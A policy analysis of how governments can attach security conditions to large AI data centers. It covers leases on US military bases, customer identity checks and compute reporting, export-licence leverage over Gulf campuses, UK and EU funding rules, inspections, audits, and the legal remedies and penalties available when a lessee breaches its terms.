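AI developers worry more about trade secrets. A rival that learns the size and timing of a training run can work out when the next model is coming and how much the developer has spent on it. Reports to a federal agency can also draw public records requests. An exemption protects confidential business information, and officials who leak trade secrets can face prosecution, but a developer may not want to rely on either. Reporting totals protects trade secrets less well than it protects privacy. At Portsmouth, for example, a total for the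 whole campus would mostly reflect OpenAI's use.

One answer is to report in broad bands, for example "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations," a few months after the run ends. The delay removes much of the information's commercial value, but the agency also learns of a dangerous run too late to stop it. It might be better to send prompt, exact reports to an independent auditor that both sides accept. The auditor would see the names, contracts and usage records, and would tell the agency how many customers the provider checked, how many it refused and whether any run broke the rules. It would pass on a name only if it found a barred customer, a prohibited use or a refusal to answer.

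This protects customers reasonably well, but the agency then depends on the auditor's competence and honesty. The agency should at least choose the auditor from a list of firms that have no other business with the lessee. Totals are much weaker without an auditor, because a provider that has never asked who owns its customers can truthfully report that none are from Listed Countries.

The commercial objection to the checks is that customers will go elsewhere. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the 5 percent customer would pay about $19 million for its 90 days, and the lessee would not want to lose that sale because of paperwork. Small providers may find the checks hardest, since they have fewer staff to carry them out. Most members of i2Coalition, the trade group that submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) on the federal proposal, are small or medium-sized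 businesses.

The new BIS rule weakens this objection for the largest companies. An American cloud provider with data centers abroad now has to know who owns its customers there to keep buying chips, so extending the same checks to a site in Utah should cost it relatively little. A lessee with sites only in the United States would have to build the system from nothing, unlike its competitors on private land. If the agency has few bidders, it could drop the advance notice in paragraph (c) and the model testing before giving up the ban on barred customers or the identity checks. The ban and the identity checks affect few legitimate customers, and without them the agency could not reliably tell whose work the other reports describe.

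## Conditions on AI campuses outside the United States

The US government has no right to enter or repossess a data center in Abu Dhabi, because the land belongs to another state. It can still set some of the conditions a landlord would, including ownership rules and limits on customers, because the site needs American chips. Britain and the European Union set their own conditions on sites they host or fund, though most of those sites need American chips too.

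### How chips give leverage

A company needs a license from BIS, the US export control bureau, to send advanced AI chips to many countries. BIS can refuse, limit the number of chips, or attach conditions about security, customers and reporting. American export law still applies to the chips after delivery, so the buyer may need permission to ship them to a third country or sell them locally. Violators can be fined, prosecuted or banned from buying more American technology.

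BIS can stop new shipments quickly. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license, effective immediately, to sell its two best AI chips to China. BIS regulations also require a license for the most advanced chips worldwide, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains, but BIS enforces this only for certain countries and for companies with headquarters or parents in places such as China. It could presumably start enforcing the requirement in Europe by changing its guidance.

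BIS has much less power over chips that have already arrived. The chips keep running if BIS later revokes the export license, and Nvidia says they contain no kill switch. BIS can withhold spare parts, some software and the next generation of chips, so a finished campus would fall behind over several years rather than shut down. The owner of a half-built campus has far more to lose, because BIS could also block the chips the campus still needs.

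### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. US officials had worried about the company's links to China, and The New York Times reported that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

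G42 and Microsoft also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, according to Microsoft (2024). It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a breach or whether either government can enforce the agreement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 through arbitration in London.

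This arrangement makes Microsoft the main supervisor. Microsoft understands the technology far better than a government office would, and London arbitration avoids a dispute in the Emirati courts. But Microsoft also owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership, so it has reasons to overlook a minor breach. An agency that uses this model should get its own right to enforce the agreement and a copy of every audit.

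CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that G42 wanted 10 to 100 times more data center capacity than its Microsoft deal outlined. Microsoft and G42 also planned a data center in Kenya. OODAloop's *Microsoft AI deal with UAE's G42 at risk over national security fears* describes concern in Washington about relying on the two companies and the Emirati government in such projects. A site in a third country adds another host government, which may not have promised the United States anything.

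### Stargate UAE and the chip licenses

G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Under the plan announced in May 2025, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts were still due to start in 2026. That is a fifth of the cluster and 4 percent of the campus, so nearly all of the chips G42 and its partners want have yet to arrive.

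Microsoft said it received licenses in September 2025 to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE. In November the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the ratio of chips to power in Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, 35,000 chips would use about 83 megawatts, or a twelfth of Stargate UAE. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favors the exports, urged the department to publish them.

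In July 2026 BIS went much further with a rule that lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. Other recipients there still need one. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that press reports were wrong to describe the hardware as license-free for the whole UAE.

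The approval for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors, so a ministry can't extend its approval to the company or contractor that runs its data center. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export licenses, have no stated role.

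The Commerce Department can write security and reporting duties into a license, but G42 no longer needs a license for new chip purchases, and the published rule attaches no such duties to them. The US–UAE technology agreement of May 2025 or private undertakings may impose some, but the public can't check. The duties in the 2025 licenses presumably still apply to the chips shipped under those licenses.

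| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again | What makes a company American |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle are to run Stargate UAE | Their powers over G42, and who could replace them |
| Staff | Nothing specific | Background checks, nationality limits and rules on remote access |
| Customers | For license-free chips, every end user must be on the approved list; the general bans on certain uses and users still apply | How G42 checks those who only rent computing time |
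| Site security | The 2025 licenses had requirements | The standard and who inspects |
| Reporting | The 2025 licenses had requirements | What the companies report, how often and to whom |

BIS's November rule on remote access probably fills part of the gap on customers, even at sites run by companies on the approved list, because the July rule left BIS's restrictions on end uses and end users in place.

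#### The April 2027 deadline

June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), said the ownership condition leaves open whether G42 must move its headquarters, accept an American parent or change its shareholders. Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of the company, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. As with a lessee on a US base, majority American ownership would give the investors little control if Sheikh Tahnoon could still appoint the managers or block the budget.

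The rule's explanation and its legal text also differ slightly. According to the explanation, the two companies must apply again if they fail to become American. Under the legal text, their approval expires on April 6 unless BIS gives notice, even if they have changed their ownership.

#### Humain

Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, started with the same allowance as G42 but still depends on a license. The July rule doesn't mention Saudi Arabia. Park told EnterpriseAM that BIS can revoke a license for a specific product or user and that the Saudi one "may be ephemeral." She suggested that the UAE's closer defense ties and the American export control officer there help explain the difference. Humain's conditions are no more public than G42's, so it is unclear whose are stricter. The Commerce Department can add conditions each time Humain needs a new license.

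### Britain's growth zones and investment review

Britain has no special lease for AI sites. Since January 2025 it has designated AI Growth Zones, places where the government helps data center companies with planning permission and power. The first was Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters and wanted a private partner to build a data center. As landlord, the authority could put the same kinds of conditions in a lease as the US Department of Energy can.

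Most of the later zones are largely on private land, where the government cannot set conditions through a lease. The published selection criteria mainly covered power, land and planning, and do not appear to limit foreign ownership. The government has promised cheaper electricity for zones in Scotland and northern England. It could make that discount depend on security terms, so that a company would lose money every month it broke them.

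A separate law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, governs ownership checks across the UK. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. A deal completed without approval is legally void. The data infrastructure category originally covered mainly companies serving public bodies. In 2025 the government proposed extending it to commercial data centers more generally, so investors should check the current regulations.

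A lease of land doesn't require notification, but ministers can review one if it gives someone more control over a sensitive site. They can do so up to five years after an unreported deal, if they act within six months of learning about it. They can then impose conditions or order the parties to undo the deal. The act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, so a hostile investor can't avoid it by using a British company.

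These powers would have been useful in the MineOne case, where American officials learned of the purchase only through a tip. However, the act deals with who gains control of companies and assets, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary customer who rents time on shared machines. A British landlord that wants identity checks on such customers would need to require those checks in its lease.

### The European Union's gigafactories

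The European Union is using public money to attach conditions to up to seven "AI gigafactories," very large computing sites that private consortia will build and run. The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) dates the legal basis to January 20, 2026. The EU and national governments are offering up to €10 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories'*.

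The larger projects must start with computing power equal to at least 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and grow to 100,000. Bids for them were due on December 3, 2026, and bids for the medium-sized projects are due on February 4, 2027, according to the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers. EuroHPC JU hasn't announced any winners yet.

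#### Who may own and run one

Each consortium needs a coordinator, a company that leads the project and signs for the other members. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), companies or people established in the EU must control the coordinator. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require any individuals who control it to be citizens of a member state. An American living in Paris could therefore control a coordinator under the regulation but not under the tender.

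The tender's test of control resembles the American test for foreign influence. Officials look at votes, vetoes, board seats, loans and commercial dependence at every level of ownership. In one of their examples, a shareholder has 60 percent of a company and four others have 10 percent each, but major decisions need more than 75 percent. The largest shareholder can't pass a major decision alone, but it has control because it is the only one that can block one alone. Power over the budget or the appointment of senior managers can be enough by itself to give control. The American lessee described earlier, in which a foreign state fund held 45 percent and could block the budget, would probably fail the tender's test.

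The rules for other consortium members are much looser. A company can join if it is established in an OECD country or in one that has signed certain technology partnerships with the EU or its allies. The tender's list of partnerships includes Pax Silica, an American-led group that the UAE joined in January 2026, so Emirati companies may be eligible. The KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium that a non-European cloud company dominates. Under the tender, a non-European cloud company cannot control the coordinator, but it can join the consortium or become its largest customer.

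EuroHPC JU also limits who can run the computers. Staff of the coordinator or the hosting company must do the critical technical work inside the EU. The coordinator and the hosting company can't subcontract core operations to companies established outside the EU, which would rule out the kind of remote maintenance from China that Microsoft once used for Pentagon systems. Operating data and logs must also stay in the EU.

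#### The exception for large customers

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that these conditions may not apply to "anchor customers," the large buyers whose contracts help pay for a site. An American cloud company could take a big share of the machines and run its own services on them. Open Future argues that the project might then strengthen the companies Europe wants to depend on less.

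That criticism is fair on European independence but weaker on security. The tender requires screening of all final users, explicitly including those who buy from an anchor customer. A public body made up of the European Commission and the governments funding the site must also approve in advance any access agreement with a foreign entity that might raise security concerns.

Changes of ultimate ownership and any move of critical equipment out of the EU need the same public body's approval. The operator submits an audit report every January. If an ineligible foreign owner takes control, the contract "may have to be terminated," which leaves officials room to negotiate.

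The conditions last only as long as the contract, about six and a half years. The EU can pay at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments normally add the same amount. Private money will therefore cover most of the cost, and a consortium that no longer needs public customers could decline to renew. EuroHPC JU does have one strong incentive to offer, because most of its money is for a second phase, from 2028, and it can withhold that money from a consortium that has performed badly. This incentive depends on the next EU budget providing the money.

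### Land, chips and public money compared

| Question | Land | Chips | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check compliance? | The landlord's inspectors, under the lease | The supplier's government, but on-site visits need the host's cooperation | The funder's auditors, under the contract |
| How fast can supply stop? | Months or years if the lease allows time to cure and lenders can step in; faster under a right to revoke | New shipments can stop in a day | The next payment can stop, but other customers can keep the site running |
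| What happens to installed chips? | They belong to the tenant or its supplier, but the landlord can eventually make them leave | They keep working, with fewer repairs and upgrades | The consortium keeps them |

The EU could have had more control over the installed chips. The regulation allowed EuroHPC JU to pay for part of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years. The tender instead commits EuroHPC JU to buying computing time, so the consortium must raise the money and run the equipment, but it will own all of it.

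A host country can also give up most of its power to inspect a site. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data center in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. Emirati officials are interested in similar "digital embassies," according to EnterpriseAM, though no Gulf state has one yet. A landlord agency should avoid such an arrangement with a commercial tenant, because it would have to rely on the tenant's own account of what happens at the site.

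American landlord agencies can lease land in stages, much as chip licenses allow delivery in stages. An agency with 1,000 acres could lease 250 at first and give the tenant an option on the rest, which the tenant could exercise only after passing a security audit. Losing the option would hurt a company that planned to expand, but it wouldn't interrupt service to existing customers or remove the lenders' collateral in the first buildings. The agency would have to include these terms in its solicitation.

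### The case for and against the Gulf deals

Supporters cite the need for more computing capacity. The Middle East Institute argues that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI and that the United States can't outbuild China without partners abroad. The Gulf has energy, land and money. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the institute, told EnterpriseAM that the region and the big American cloud companies now depend on each other too much to separate abruptly.

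Supporters also argue that a refusal would push the Gulf toward China and leave Washington with no say over the region's data centers. CSIS found that China was pressing hard for influence in the UAE, and the Microsoft deal gave G42 a reason to drop Chinese equipment. But according to EnterpriseAM, no rival chip yet matches Nvidia's current generation for training. The threat to buy elsewhere is therefore fairly weak for now, and the United States could probably have demanded more, including published conditions.

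Critics doubt that security decided who got the chips. The Wall Street Journal linked the July rule to Emirati help in the war against Iran, including dozens of airstrikes. Shortly before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the rule and wanted the commerce secretary to testify. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Even if there is none, a threat to cut off chips is less believable when Washington needs the UAE as a military ally.

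The war also showed that data centers abroad can come under military attack, a danger that few leases on American bases need to consider. Attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data center zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it couldn't restore data that customers had stored in only one of them. Security consultants told Forbes that advanced protection can account for up to 5 percent of construction costs, but fences and vehicle barriers don't stop missiles. A license could require backup copies in another country, although each extra copy of model weights would give thieves another target.

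The host country controls the police and the army, so in a serious dispute it could take over the building whatever the companies had promised. The United States could stop the next shipment but couldn't recover weights that someone had already copied. The deals therefore seem easier to defend when the campus is used by American companies to serve ordinary customers than when it is used to train or store the most capable models. The case for the deals would be stronger if the Commerce Department published the security conditions and made each large delivery depend on an inspection of the last one. Making these changes will get harder as more of the campus is finished.

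## Checking compliance and enforcing the lease

A landlord agency can send its own inspectors into a data center on an American base, which the Commerce Department can't do in Abu Dhabi without Emirati cooperation. But a walk-through can show only part of what the lease covers. The table lists five ways of checking, from least to most demanding, and what each could reveal.

| Check | Ownership | Security | Use of the compute |
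|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Owners the lessee knows about and admits to | Whether the lessee claims to meet the standard | Names and totals, as the provider reports them |
| Incident reports | Little, apart from unapproved changes | Break-ins and losses that someone noticed | Barred customers that the provider discovered |
| Inspection | Almost nothing | Fences, locks, staff lists, chip counts, data limits | How many machines are busy, but not with what |
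| Outside audit | Money and control, traced through contracts and bank records | Whether the controls work when tested | Customer files, compared with invoices and usage records |
| Resident inspectors | Changes in who gives the orders | Shortcuts that staff take between audits | Unusual jobs, and what the staff think of them |

### From certificates to audits

An annual certificate costs the agency almost nothing, but the lessee chooses what to put in it. The military has had this problem with private companies that run family housing on its bases. The Government Accountability Office found that the services' performance measures did not meaningfully measure the condition of the homes, according to Housing Online. In 2021 one of the companies, Balfour Beatty Communities, pleaded guilty to fraud after its staff falsified repair records to earn bonus fees. It paid more than $65 million and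 continued to manage military homes.

A data center provider could report an equally meaningless figure by claiming to have checked 100 percent of its customers when it had only asked each one for an email address. The lease should therefore require the underlying records as well as the totals, and a named executive should sign the certificate.

Incident reports depend on the lessee noticing a problem and admitting to it. The lease should define "incident" to include failed attempts to breach security, and it should set short deadlines for reporting, perhaps 24 hours for a first notice and 15 days for a full account. It should also treat a lessee that reports a breach promptly more leniently than one that hides it, or the lessee will have a reason not to look for breaches. If a large site reports no incidents for a year, the agency should first suspect poor detection.

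Doran and colleagues note that the government may keep inspection rights on federal land throughout construction and operation. The lease should allow inspectors to make some visits without notice, interview staff privately and copy records. The inspectors, not the lessee, should choose which racks to open.

Inspecting racks at random is more likely to catch a careless lessee with widespread faults than a spy who tampered with a few machines. If 5 percent of the 1,170 racks on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus contained a banned component, an inspector who opened 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only ten racks had been altered, the chance would fall to around 40 percent.

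An outside auditor can also test the lessee's claims. The auditor could set up a company with suspicious foreign owners, try to rent 2,000 chips, and see whether the provider asks the right questions. This would reveal more about the identity checks than reading the provider's policy. The auditor could also hire hackers to attack the site under agreed rules. A customer can finish a large training run in 90 days, so an annual audit may start long after a barred customer has left. The auditor should therefore receive usage records every month.

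### Resident inspectors and METR's access to Anthropic

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating American nuclear power plant. They have offices there, can enter without notice and get to know the staff. No data center lease is known to require a similar arrangement, but an AI company recently tried one with an outside evaluator.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything about its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's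 employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

A landlord agency that copied these terms would not get customer data, the information it most needs. METR can do much of its research on the risks from Anthropic's models without that data, but an inspector needs it to find barred customers. The lease should give resident inspectors the customer files, under the consent and confidentiality terms that the compute access clause already requires.

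METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* discusses the announcement in light of researchers' concerns that AI companies could influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling access.

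METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, showed the limits. It gave the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing. In its review of a 2025 pilot report, METR had judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

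Outsiders have to trust METR on much of the November assessment. A landlord agency can avoid this by requiring inspectors to send it the complete report and letting the lessee redact only the public version. Anthropic invited METR in, but the agency should appoint the inspectors itself, because a lessee that wanted less scrutiny could choose a weaker evaluator or let the agreement lapse.

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell pointed out that large banks, Anthropic's own comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. The criticism seems fair for a company with many models and offices, but six inspectors could probably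 count machines, review new customers and follow up on incidents at a single site. At an assumed $400,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of the construction cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus.

### How the military oversaw earlier leases

These checks help only if the agency uses them, and the military's record is discouraging. GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2011) covers the 17 enhanced use leases the services had in place in September 2010. The auditors studied nine closely, three from each service.

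The most basic failure was at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, which was not one of the nine. A company leased 8.3 acres there in 2005 for offices and laboratories. It built nothing and paid no rent, but the Air Force didn't end the lease until December 2010. Missed rent is the easiest breach to detect and prove, so a military service that takes five years to act on it may take longer to act on a disputed foreign investor.

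Seven of the nine leases didn't let the government revoke at will, mainly because commercial lenders wouldn't finance construction if it could. The services couldn't document, for any of the seven, how the secretary had decided that giving up this power served the public interest or national defense. One of the seven, at Naval Base San Diego, still let the Navy end the lease if the government needed the property or if the lessee's use no longer fitted federal purposes. That lessee was helping to build ships for the Navy, so its position differed from that of a company borrowing billions for commercial computers, but the lease is a useful precedent for keeping part of the power to revoke.

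At Fort Sam Houston in Texas, the Army leased out three old buildings in the middle of the base. It later ran short of office space and considered taking back the one building that the lessee hadn't renovated. The Army had no right to terminate the lease, and officials expected taking the building back to be very expensive, so they converted an old barracks instead. At Hill Air Force Base in Utah, the Air Force had promised to hand over a site free of tenants, although a military repair center was using part of it. Moving the center would cost $37 million to $45 million. If it stayed, officials thought the lessee could sue for $41 million.

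From fiscal 2006 to 2010, the Air Force spent $40.3 million running its leasing program, including $33.9 million on consultants, and received $29.9 million in rent and services. Managing a lease can therefore cost more than a low rent brings in, even before anyone pays for security inspectors.

#### What has changed since 2011

The Army and the Navy issued new guidance in 2013, and the Air Force began reviewing its signed leases every quarter, according to the follow-up notes GAO published with its report. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented.

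The signed leases proved much harder to fix. Several lacked a legally required clause to renegotiate if the land became taxable. The Defense Department first reported that the Army had added the clause to four of its seven leases, but in March 2014 it corrected that number to one. The Army was terminating another lease, and the lessees of the other five wouldn't agree to the change. The auditors accepted that the Army had tried. A landlord agency that forgets to include an inspection right in a 2027 lease should expect the lessee to refuse if it asks for one in 2030.

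The review covered money, legal formalities and management. The auditors didn't test guards, staff checks or computer security, and GAO doesn't appear to have done a similar review of the new data center leases. Congress may add some oversight of its own. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that a committee added language to the House defense spending bill for fiscal 2027 requiring scrutiny of data centers proposed for bases.

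### The remedies, from notice to removal

The agency needs responses of different strengths to a breach, because if the lease only lets it send a warning letter or take back the site, it will usually send the letter.

| Remedy | What happens | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency states the breach and the evidence | It may have to reveal secret sources |
| Cure period | The lessee gets time to fix the fault | The harm can continue in the meantime |
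| Payment | The lessee pays a set sum or more rent | Courts may reject a sum meant to punish |
| Suspension of access | A person, customer or network link is cut off | Innocent customers may share the equipment |
| Takeover of operations | A standby operator runs the site | Others own the chips, software and data |
| Revocation | The lease ends early | Lenders, bankruptcy law, damages and backup power |
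| Removal | Equipment and data leave the site | Cost, and the time needed to move customers |

Cure periods suit problems that cause harm slowly, such as a broken fence or late paperwork. Suppose the agency finds a barred customer renting 3,000 chips, as in the earlier example. If the lessee has 60 days to cure and its lenders have another 90, the customer could keep using the chips for 150 days. In that time it would pay about $32 million at $3 per chip-hour and could perform 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold. The lease should require the lessee to stop the harm within hours and use the cure period to repair whatever allowed it. A few breaches, such as lying about who controls the company, should have no cure period.

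Suspension is the most useful remedy because the agency can limit it to the person or company at fault. The agency can withdraw one technician's pass, order the operator to disconnect one customer, or bar the lessee from taking on new large customers until it passes an audit. A ban on new customers costs the lessee money without affecting anyone already using the site. The lease has to give the agency these powers expressly, and the lessee's contracts have to allow the lessee to comply.

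A military real estate office can't run a data center after a takeover, so the lease should name a standby operator that the agency has already screened. That company will need passwords, software licenses and the cooperation of whoever owns the chips. It will also want the government to promise to cover any claims against it. National Law Review lists limits on such promises among the ways that base projects differ from private ones. At Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, the Army promised to cover all of an escrow agent's liabilities, and GAO found that this open-ended promise broke the law against spending money that Congress hasn't approved. The lessee would have to cover the standby operator instead, through insurance or a deposit.

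If the agency revokes the lease, the lessee may refuse to leave, and the agency might need a court order to evict it. After that, a crew removing 20 racks a day would need about two months to empty Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. The agency should supervise the destruction of stored data and require a written account of where every copy of the model weights went.

### Why ending a lease is difficult

#### Lenders' rights

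Lenders can lose money through the lessee's misconduct, so they normally ask for a copy of every notice, extra time to cure defaults, and the right to take over the lease or sell it to another company. Many also want a promise of a new lease on the same terms if the old one ends. CoStar warns that leases on military land raise underwriting problems that ordinary commercial property does not.

If a hostile investor secretly controls the lessee, a lender that forecloses can remove that investor while keeping the site in use, which the agency may prefer to an empty building. But foreclosure can take a year, and the lender will look for the buyer who pays the most.

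A lease can give lenders a fair chance to protect their money without letting them delay urgent action. It could allow them 90 days to cure a default and another 180 days to find an approved buyer, while all suspensions stay in force. A new lease should require the agency's consent, as a change of control does.

#### Bankruptcy

A lessee can file for bankruptcy, which automatically stops most landlords from ending the lease or evicting the lessee without the court's permission. Agencies can usually keep enforcing public safety laws, but a court may treat an agency enforcing its own lease as an ordinary landlord.

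A bankrupt company normally has 120 days to decide whether to keep a commercial lease, and the court can extend this by 90 days. To keep the lease, the company must generally cure its defaults and show that it can meet the lease's terms in future. A clause that ends the lease because of the bankruptcy is usually unenforceable. The company may be able to sell the lease despite a ban on transfers, although restrictions on transferring federal contracts might let the agency refuse.

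A lease that ended before the lessee filed for bankruptcy generally stays ended, so a lessee has a strong reason to file during the cure period. A bankruptcy court is much less likely to interfere with protections that come from public law rather than the lease, such as a base commander's authority to keep people off a base, export controls, and orders from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The agency should consult its bankruptcy lawyers before it sends the first notice.

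#### Damages for a broken promise

An agency that wrongly ends a lease can owe the lessee large damages. The leading case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favorable accounting rules. Congress restricted those rules in 1989, and some of the banks collapsed. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but the government had to pay for breaking its contracts. More than 100 similar claims followed.

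A data center lessee could make a similar argument. Suppose the secretary gives up the right to revoke at will, the lessee spends $2 billion, and Congress then orders certain data centers off military land. The government could reply that it isn't liable for laws that affect everyone. That defense would be weaker for a law aimed at companies leasing from the military. The lease should state that the lessee accepts the risk of new security laws, and list any exceptions.

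The agency may also be wrong about the facts. If the government ends a federal purchasing contract for breach and a court later finds no breach, the termination counts as one for the government's convenience. The company recovers its costs, but not the profits it expected. A lease could limit damages in a similar way.

Lenders would accept this more readily if they knew where the money would come from. The $500,000 annual limit on payments under a military lease probably prevents the service from promising large compensation from its own budget. The lease could instead require that the price paid by the next lessee go first to the lenders and then to the former lessee.

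#### The government's own dependence

An agency may hesitate to shut down a site that its own base relies on. The Army's November 2026 request requires the lessee to supply emergency power for at least 14 days as part of the rent. The Department of the Air Force wants first refusal on a data center's own power supply, and said in October 2025 that it might also buy computing services. The Army has called its planned data centers "a critical resource," which would make it awkward for an official who had signed that description to close one.

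Separate leases for the power plant and the data center would let the agency end one and keep the other. If the data center's lease ended, the plant would lose its largest customer, so its owner would need another buyer for the electricity or enough savings to run for a year without one. The base should also keep its own generators for essential equipment. If the military starts using the site's computers, it should be able to move that work elsewhere within a time it has tested.

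### What the Army's November terms change

The Army's latest request addresses some of these obstacles before anyone signs by barring bidders from negotiating the substantive terms of the sample lease. Lenders therefore can't weaken its remedies one at a time in exchange for financing. For the same reason, any gap in the sample will probably appear in the lease for every site. Bidders can send questions until January 6, 2027, and the Army should use that time to look for missing clauses.

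A lender can't take Army land as security, so it can't become the base's landlord or sell the land after a default. It can still rely on the lessee's income, equipment and contracts. According to Holland & Knight, the Army must also approve any arrangement that uses one project as security for another's debts. Without that rule, the failure of a power plant in another state could put a financially sound data center on a base under new owners.

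The Army will generally reject financing that limits its right to terminate. This protects whatever rights the lease already contains but adds none. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and bidders with the largest loans will ask for one. The Army's power to approve new owners, by contrast, lets it prevent a problem instead of having to end a lease to correct it.

The decommissioning bond makes removal more credible. An independent engineer estimates the cost, and the lessee can't subtract the equipment's resale value. That rule is sensible because the chips may belong to another company or be obsolete by then. But the bond pays only for clearing the site, so it won't compensate anyone for stolen weights or discourage a lessee from serving a barred customer. An agency that wants money for those breaches needs a second bond or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay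 on demand.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a lessee can earn $50 million by breaking the access rules and expects a 20 percent chance of getting caught. If the lessee cares only about money, a penalty of more than $250 million, including any profit it has to return, would deter it, because 20 percent of that penalty is more than the $50 million gain.

The amount the agency needs falls as detection improves, from $100 million at a 50 percent chance of detection to $62.5 million at 80 percent. Annual audits that each have a 20 percent chance of finding a continuing breach have about a 67 percent chance of finding it within five years. But a customer who leaves after 90 days faces one audit at most.

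A $250 million penalty isn't a very credible threat. American courts enforce an agreed payment if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they reject one that is mainly a punishment. A landlord would have trouble showing such a loss, just as it would when claiming ordinary damages. The lessee may also be a company with no other assets, and the penalty could push it into bankruptcy before it pays. A parent company's guarantee or a letter of credit would solve the bankruptcy problem. At an assumed fee of 1 percent, a $250 million letter of credit would cost the lessee $2.5 million a year.

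The agency could instead set a higher rent and reduce it for each year in which the lessee follows the security terms. If the reduction were $20 million, a lessee that falsely certified compliance would be concealing a $20 million debt to the government. The False Claims Act might allow the government to recover three times that amount. A court could still decide that the higher rent was a disguised penalty, so the agency would need to show that the lower rent reflected real savings, such as fewer inspections. A $60 million recovery would deter the $50 million breach only if detection were very likely.

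Revocation would cost the lessee much more. If the lessee would lose a $2 billion facility, a 20 percent chance of detection makes the expected loss $400 million, eight times the $50 million gain. The threat could therefore work even if the lessee doubted that the agency would follow through. The table shows how likely revocation must be, once the agency detects the breach, for the expected loss to exceed the gain. The middle row uses the share of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus cost that goes to buildings and power, and the last row assumes that lenders supplied 80 percent of the money.

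| What the lessee would lose | Amount | Chance of revocation needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole facility | $2 billion | More than 12.5% |
| Buildings and power equipment, if it can resell or move the chips | About $634 million | More than 39% |
| Its own investment | $400 million | More than 62.5% |

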